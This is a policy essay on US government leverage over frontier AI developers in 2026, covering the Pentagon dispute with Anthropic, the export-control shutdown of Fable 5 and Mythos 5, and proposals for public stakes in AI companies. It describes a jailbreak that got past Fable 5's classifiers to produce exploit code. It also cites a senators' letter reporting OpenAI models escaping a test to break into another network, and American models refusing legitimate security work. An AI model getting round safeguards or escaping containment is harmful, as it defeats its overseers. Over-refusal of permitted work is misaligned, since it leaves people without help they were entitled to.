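Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal business and its private dealings with defense contractors.

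### Should a supplier limit what the military does?

The argument for the government starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not Anthropic's chief executive. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any other role in operations, but even this one could matter during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product when the military relies on it. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

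One argument for Anthropic is that a promise to do only what is lawful is weaker than it sounds. In classified operations, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often without a judge. The promise is weaker still if AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that lawmakers never considered. A developer also knows more than its customers about how its model fails. And Anthropic told the Pentagon about its limits on use before any new contract existed, when the Pentagon could still buy from someone else.

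DuPont is a partial precedent. It left Hanford and later returned to nuclear work on its own conditions, but those conditions were about running the work. DuPont never asked for a say in how the military used the bombs, and that kind of say is closer to what Anthropic wanted.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. An elected government should decide what its armed forces do, but it doesn't follow that any particular company has to help. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The positions are harder to reconcile when the government has no good substitute. In February Hegseth had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. When several developers compete, one company's refusal leaves the military with a somewhat worse or less convenient option. If a single company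 had a model far ahead of the rest, its refusal could deny the country a major capability, and the government would be much more tempted to compel it. The government's interest in Mythos weeks after the ban suggests how quickly its need for a particular model can change.

### Exclusion and compulsion

When a government excludes a company as a supplier, the company loses revenue but still decides what to train, what to release and what terms to set. If the government compels the company instead, it makes some of those decisions itself. The supply chain designation was an exclusion, so it doesn't meet the stricter test for soft nationalization given earlier. It hurt Anthropic badly, but officials didn't replace the company's decision with their own. A DPA order to supply Claude without restrictions would have met the test, as the June 2026 export-control order on Fable 5 did.

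The February measures show how excluding a company can become a way of compelling it. Hegseth's announcement covered every company that did business with the military, including the cloud providers that rent Anthropic nearly all its computing. If they had obeyed it literally, Anthropic could hardly have operated. Even a less literal reading was expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies would hold to a contract term at that price, whether or not the law required them to give it up. In his order, Trump also openly threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate during the six-month phase-out.

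Lin's ruling removed the broadest penalties, and the D.C. Circuit's decision left a narrower one in place. That penalty may still influence other developers, because Hegseth's January directive requires the same "any lawful use" term from all of them. A company that signs a contract with that term gives up much of its say over military use without the government needing the DPA, though it can still set terms for its civilian customers. Anthropic has so far kept its two prohibitions, but the Pentagon can buy AI for the prohibited uses from companies that accepted its terms.

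## The Fable 5 shutdown: who decides when a model is released

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what one customer could do with Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further by barring foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company ended up withdrawing them from everyone. This was the first time the US government had limited the release of a frontier model. Both models were back within three weeks, but the episode changed what developers expect from the White House before a major launch.

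### Mythos, the model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but declined to offer it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software that human experts had studied for decades, then combine several of them into a working attack without help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted US security agencies before adding about 40 more software companies. Anthropic later gave the administration a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

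Anthropic decided by itself to withhold Mythos. But a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell concedes that releasing it is a question of public safety as well as business. Anthropic also asked officials to approve its list of users, which gave them a say in who could have the model. After that, it was harder to argue that the next launch was not the government's concern. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus put this more harshly after the shutdown: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

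The cooperation soon deteriorated. Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but by then security officials trusted Anthropic less. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

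### The executive order of June 2

Mythos also changed the White House's approach to AI policy. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, and officials were considering an order that would give the government a role before models are released, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

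Most of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns the defense of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on frontier models, tells agencies to develop a process for classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

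Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The statement was therefore not a promise that Washington would not license AI, although many people took it as one. A president probably couldn't have created a licensing scheme by order anyway. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would immediately have blocked one without a plausible basis in a statute. The Commerce Department found a statute to rely on ten days later.

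### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and officials had not objected.

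On June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

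On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, they called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it released that night. It now needed a license to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person lived. Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick by phone that this meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model, though Anthropic's older ones stayed available.

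Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a dozen questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), including who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, which nobody outside it seemed to know. In practice, after the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate, several agency heads had to approve, one after another.

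On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to a Semafor story quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) and Anthropic reported that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1.

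### Why a rule about foreigners also shut out Americans

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to notify one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a normal rule requires. The department had sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

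Under a doctrine called "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreign customers in New York as well as in London, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and even a passport check at login would have missed many cases. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that businesses build models into software that sends requests automatically, so a foreign employee can end up using one indirectly. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no time to prepare, so it switched the models off for everyone, which meant that Commerce's use of export law also removed them from the domestic market.

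Its power to do so is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions in the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. One concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that such users might get hold of the models, but this hardly explains why the ban included Canadians. The other provision lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

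Both provisions also require that something count as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad would very likely qualify, but customers never receive the weights. They send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it. Its best argument for counting access to a model as an export is probably distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules on deemed exports exempt finished software even when a skilled engineer could reverse-engineer it, which is a similar risk.

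Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He finds its authority at least plausible on its face, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. That would justify controls on those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them. Rozenshtein also points out that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Its supporters evidently thought that existing law did not reach that far. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and for ordinary users of Fable 5 that seems right. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated,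 but a company called Legion Legaltech sued over it on June 23, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Neither side disputes this, but they disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results.

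Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had tried the same tasks on other models, and that several weaker ones had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the jailbreak had only bypassed refusals within that margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of dangerous abilities at once.

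Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. On June 14 a group of security researchers published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village helped draft the letter, and its *On Fable and Export Controls* explains why the organization wanted a more transparent process.

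Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence. If a small, older model can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 from the public doesn't deprive attackers of much. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government's worry was more reasonable than its critics allowed. Only the safeguards separated ordinary users from the abilities of Mythos, so one hole in them might mean there were others. However, this reasoning would block any model of this kind, since nobody knows how to make safeguards that can't be bypassed.

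CAISI's role is hard to interpret. After CAISI and the NSA rejected the first fixes, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is difficult to see why the model had to be switched off while Anthropic closed the gap in them, even if the gap was worth closing.

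Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again after the supply chain designation. An official told Axios that no other model was a comparable threat, which is hard to reconcile with reports that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos. But two weeks later, OpenAI also restricted a launch under government pressure. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why officials acted so abruptly, but their worry about hacking extended to other companies.

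### Amazon and the cloud providers as a check

Amazon had a lot to lose from the shutdown. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also rents computers to Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. That makes its warning more credible than a rival's would have been, although Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked for feedback on the model.

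Cloud companies are well placed to check a developer because they have skilled security teams, early access to new models, and access to senior officials. They could refuse to host a model they considered unsafe. Amazon instead alerted Anthropic and then the government, and left the decision to the state.

This kind of check has weaknesses. A cloud company can go to officials without first publishing its evidence or letting the developer respond to it. It may also have mixed motives. Google, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud but also trains competing models, so it could gain if a warning delayed a rival's launch.

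Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to put in, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. If the government adopted such a scale, developers could better predict when it would step in, but the companies it supervises would have written the standard.

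### The framework nobody published

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but decided not to release it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The hacking ability that makes a model "covered" is classified. Officials went through the document with selected companies on August 4. The public knows about the framework mainly through people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

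By those accounts, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and a log of everyone who does. Officials from various agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but places the review at the point when a delay hurts the developer most.

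Semafor reported that the framework's secrecy may keep out companies that officials did not brief, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Even the companies that saw the text were relying largely on memory in September, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

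### Whether improvised orders can last

OpenAI provided the best evidence that the June order affected companies other than Anthropic. On June 26 it said it would offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. No reported order required this. According to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said this was the best way to work with the administration toward wider access, but that such a process should not become the "long-term default". An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order had in effect set up involuntary licensing from the start, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

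An order doesn't need to be lawful to have this effect. Developers earn the most from a new model while it is ahead of its rivals, which may be for only a few months. Anthropic won its first injunction against the Pentagon's ban 17 days after suing. That is fast for a federal court, but it is almost as long as the 18 days that the export controls on Fable 5 lasted. A company in that position will often do better to negotiate, even if it expects to win in court. In the talks, Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards and to set aside computing power for government testing, and these commitments may well outlast the order that led to them.

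The government can now delay releases, but it hasn't yet shown that it can refuse one permanently. It also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban on a leading American model would have shaken confidence in the whole industry. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, five senators wrote that one Chinese AI developer's stock price had roughly doubled after the shutdown, and warned that customers who can't rely on American models will switch to Chinese ones. A new president could drop the framework without asking Congress, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that only legislation would bind both this administration and the next.

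Anthropic wants legislation too. On the night of the shutdown, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay earlier that month, adding that outside experts should assess the risks and that the law should guard against political favoritism. This position is partly self-interested, since clear rules for every developer would protect Anthropic from an administration it was fighting in court. Such a law would still transfer real power to the government, because a regulator with good evidence could keep a model off the market for as long as the danger lasted, whereas a company can negotiate its way out of an improvised order in a few weeks.

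Even a law would have trouble controlling open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The August framework leaves them out, and its text reportedly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. Commerce could shut down Fable 5 only because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. As an example of where this may lead, the senators cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because safeguards made American models refuse too much of the work.

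## Public shares in AI companies

The order on Fable 5 showed that the government can control a model without owning any part of the company that developed it. Public shareholdings, by contrast, could bring in money but no say over models, unless the shares carry votes. In summer 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of every large AI company, President Trump said the government might take stakes without specifying their size, and OpenAI reportedly suggested 5%.

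### Three proposals

Some proposals for public shares have come from the AI industry itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to sources cited by Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Anthropic had already suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". Sanders's staff quote this suggestion in a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* as evidence that the industry supports the principle.

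Sanders announced his bill at the start of June and released the text on June 18. Trump began talking about stakes on June 5, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". Five days later he said he would invite "12 or 15 executives" to discuss it. He didn't say who would hold the shares or whether they would carry voting rights. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for the plan. According to Ma, officials and companies had discussed voluntary transfers, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for every household.

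On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Altman reportedly wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to put 5% into the same fund, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that any of them would. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). Anthropic has thus supported public funds in general without offering any of its own shares.

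| | Sanders's bill | Trump's statements | OpenAI's reported idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 50% | Unspecified | 5% |
| How the state gets it | Compulsory tax, paid in new shares | Probably voluntary transfer | Voluntary transfer |
| Who holds the shares | A Treasury fund run by a seven-member commission | Unspecified | A public fund |
| Votes and board seats | Both | Unspecified | Unclear |
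| Who gets the income | The public, as Congress decides | The public, perhaps as dividends | The public |
| December 2026 | Not passed | No stake in a leading developer announced | No agreement announced |

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats made large gains in the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation*, 2026), so the bill may get more attention next year. But unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Voluntary gifts have also become harder to arrange, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and its new shareholders might well object to giving away 5% of the company.

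### Half of every company, in new shares

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (US Senate, 2026), would make each company issue new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The Treasury would get half of every class of share, including any special class that lets founders or a trust choose directors. A company that issued too few shares would owe 60%, which would give the public a majority.

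The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Reason (2026) notes that using receipts covers companies that have never made a profit. The test also covers many that don't train frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated the fund's value from share prices at the time (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). OpenAI and Anthropic were then worth about $1.8 trillion together, so half of their shares would have supplied about an eighth of the $7 trillion. Most of the rest would presumably have come from chipmakers and cloud companies. Those with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

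A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and fill the board seats they entitled it to. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with Senate confirmation and no more than four from one party. Members could not own AI shares, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The directors chosen by the commission would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

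Exactly half of the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority. It would usually be enough to win too, because the other shareholders would rarely all vote the same way. Although the bill is formally a tax, it would transfer control of the companies as well as half of their value.

The commission would have more trouble slowing the industry down. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI development, and the leaders of the largest laboratories say that none of them can slow down alone. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. That is a sensible rule against price-fixing, but it could also stop the commission from voting for the same pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

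The bill would also make raising money more expensive, because the Treasury would get a matching share whenever a company issued stock, including stock for employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and investors pay $10 billion for new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund must have $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $50 billion before. They lose $5 billion for every $10 billion raised, whatever the company is worth. OpenAI (2026) raised $122 billion in a single round in March, which under these rules would have cost its earlier private owners about $61 billion. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, expects it to slow innovation. If it did, the higher cost of raising money would probably be the main reason.

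The promised income is also uncertain. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion by Sanders's estimate. His office says this could pay every American more than $1,000, but Congress could spend it on health care or housing instead. The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Companies that need their cash for data centers are unlikely to pay large dividends, so the first payments could be far below $1,000.

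### What the government got from Intel

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes of some kind in roughly 20 companies. In the best-known case, the government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using grants that Congress had meant to support American chip production. By summer 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to American Companies, a business website.

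The government's stake in Intel brought it very little control. It got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. The option discourages Intel from selling the factories but doesn't let officials run them.

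The percentage of a company that the government owns is a poor guide to its influence. To win approval for its merger with the Japanese company Nippon Steel, US Steel gave the US government a single "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and certain other business decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model without a large transfer of wealth.

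Intel is also an imperfect precedent for AI developers because it was waiting for federal grants, which Trump could exchange for shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as his usual method, with officials asking for shares in return for money that originally came without that condition. The leading developers raise their money privately and have no comparable grants to convert. They do need the government's goodwill on export controls, contracts and release reviews, but trading that goodwill for shares is more troubling.

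### What 5%, 50% and 100% would buy

OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Two weeks later, Anthropic's first public share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*).

| Public share | OpenAI | Anthropic | What the state could decide with votes | What it could decide without votes |
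|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62.5 billion | $75 billion | Nothing alone, though it could influence a close vote | Nothing |
| 50% | $625 billion | $750 billion | It could block shareholder votes and usually choose the board | Nothing, despite receiving half of any dividends |
| 100% | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion | Everything, including training and release | Nothing directly, if an independent trust held the votes |

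These figures hold only if share prices stay the same, but a law that took half of a company would probably lower its share price substantially before the state received anything.

Shareholders normally elect directors, who appoint the chief executive, who decides when to train or release a model. Even a 50% voting stake would therefore influence those decisions slowly, perhaps too slowly to stop a particular launch. By contrast, an export order took Fable 5 offline in a few hours.

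A small stake would also bring in little income each year. Five percent of both companies is worth $137.5 billion, or about $400 per American, but under Sanders's 5% payout rule it would yield at most about $20 per person a year. Half of both would yield at most about $200. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a 5% share of the remaining profits would add roughly four percentage points. One advantage of a stake over the tax is that it can gain value while a company is still losing money.

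### Turning failed developers into national laboratories

Many developers are losing money. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected losses of $14 billion for 2026 and $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2029. The 2026 figure now looks low, since The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter alone. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was doing better but had "barely turned a profit" by August, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026).

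The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think such losses could eventually justify public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they argue that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and becomes outdated within months, while rivals give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors gave up on the two companies, they propose that the government take over both and divide each in two. National laboratories overseen by Congress would do the research. Public utilities, many of them local or regional, would run the data centers and charge regulated prices. The laboratories could publish their methods, refuse advertising, and stop duplicating one another's training runs.

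This plan avoids the largest cost of nationalization, because shares in a failed company are cheap, but the government would still have to cover the running costs. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 equals a quarter of the roughly $200 billion that Congress spends on all research and development. Schneier and Sanders would also put researchers on civil service pay and let anyone who objected leave. Many would leave if Google and Meta were still hiring. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that another company would buy any part of the failed company worth keeping.

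Investors have not rejected Anthropic, which raised a record $81 billion in November. That doesn't prove it will be profitable, but it does mean the condition for the plan is some way off. The plan is also poorly suited to transformative AI. Schneier and Sanders consider human-level AI fanciful, which is partly why they expect the developers to fail. If AI did start to do the work of most employees, its owners would probably be extremely profitable, and the state would have to decide whether to take over successful companies.

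### Seizure without payment

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes seizing AI companies now without compensating their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and treats its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman rejects the example of France, which paid owners heavily when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies.

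The act is the wrong tool because none of its powers transfers ownership of a company, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. A seizure is also in tension with Ackerman's own objection to AI becoming part of the security state, since the federal government would own the models, and its military and intelligence agencies already want them. If private developers really are taking a 10% risk with everyone's life, that is a very good reason to let public officials stop a training run, but a licensing law could give them that power without giving the government ownership of the model.

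### AI as a public good

In May, Taimur Baig, chief economist at the Singaporean bank DBS, and the economist Anthony Annett made a more moderate case, for nationalizing only parts of the industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes and answers it. Baig and Annett argue that AI, like nuclear technology, is both useful and potentially catastrophic, and that if a few companies control it, they could turn economic power into political power. They add that the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for much of the early research and produced the text on which the models train.

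Khanna replies that AI, unlike uranium, has already spread too widely to guard. He also expects government laboratories to be slower and less inventive. But he accepts that the case is strongest for frontier models and much weaker for chip factories, data centers and the thousands of firms that build applications.

Baig and Annett's arguments support different policies. If the public deserves a return on its research and writing, a tax or a non-voting stake would provide it without the state having to run anything. If the danger is catastrophic misuse, the state needs authority over models, which dividends don't provide. Only the worry about concentrated power is about ownership, and it applies to governments too. People all over the world wrote the text that trained these models, so the fairness argument extends to them as well, but Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

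### The danger of a government-run AI

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", attacked the Sanders proposal on June 5, a few hours before Trump endorsed the general idea of public stakes. Sacks blamed company leaders for frightening the public about jobs and joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax". He objected more seriously that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He warned that a central government AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior.

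People increasingly get their information from AI systems, so a government that controlled the main ones could do great damage. This objection has little force against a 5% stake without votes, applies in part to the Sanders bill, and is much stronger against full ownership. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and its party limits and fixed terms would make political abuse harder. But a party that held both the White House and the Senate could fill four of the seven seats with its own members.

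Sacks also overestimates how much private ownership protects a company. The Pentagon demanded AI without Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and the Commerce Department had Fable 5 shut down, although neither owned shares in the company. Anthropic could still refuse the Pentagon and sue. A company whose board answered to a public commission would be less likely to do either, which is the best reason to fear a large public stake with voting rights.

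### When the regulator is also a shareholder

OpenAI suggested giving the government a 5% stake days after it restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 under government pressure. Nobody has shown that the two were connected, but a company that gives shares to the government while officials are reviewing its models will appear to be buying favorable treatment. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) identifies regulatory conflict as one of the main questions about the plan.

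The government can also put pressure on the companies. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the plan as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". Intel's experience gives this some support, since Trump publicly demanded its chief executive's resignation about two weeks before the company agreed to hand over shares.

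Even honest officials would have a reason to be lenient. If the government owned half of OpenAI and a blocked release cut the share price by 10%, the public would lose $62.5 billion on paper. With a 5% stake, the loss would be $6.25 billion, which is much easier to accept. Officials might also favor the companies they partly owned over new competitors and over open-weight models, which earn the fund nothing. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, would remove the temptation to favor one of them, but officials would still be tempted to protect them all.

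Congress could reduce the conflict by accepting only non-voting shares, placing them in an independent fund, and leaving safety decisions to an agency with no stake in the fund's returns. The Sanders bill does some of this, since the commission would manage the shares but would not license or test models. The bill would also forbid the fund from rescuing a failing company. Even with all these rules, politicians would still face pressure from voters. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. If every American received a check that rose and fell with AI share prices, a politician who wanted to delay a dangerous model would be asking voters to accept a smaller check.

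## The White House accord and the state laws: companies left in charge, with duties

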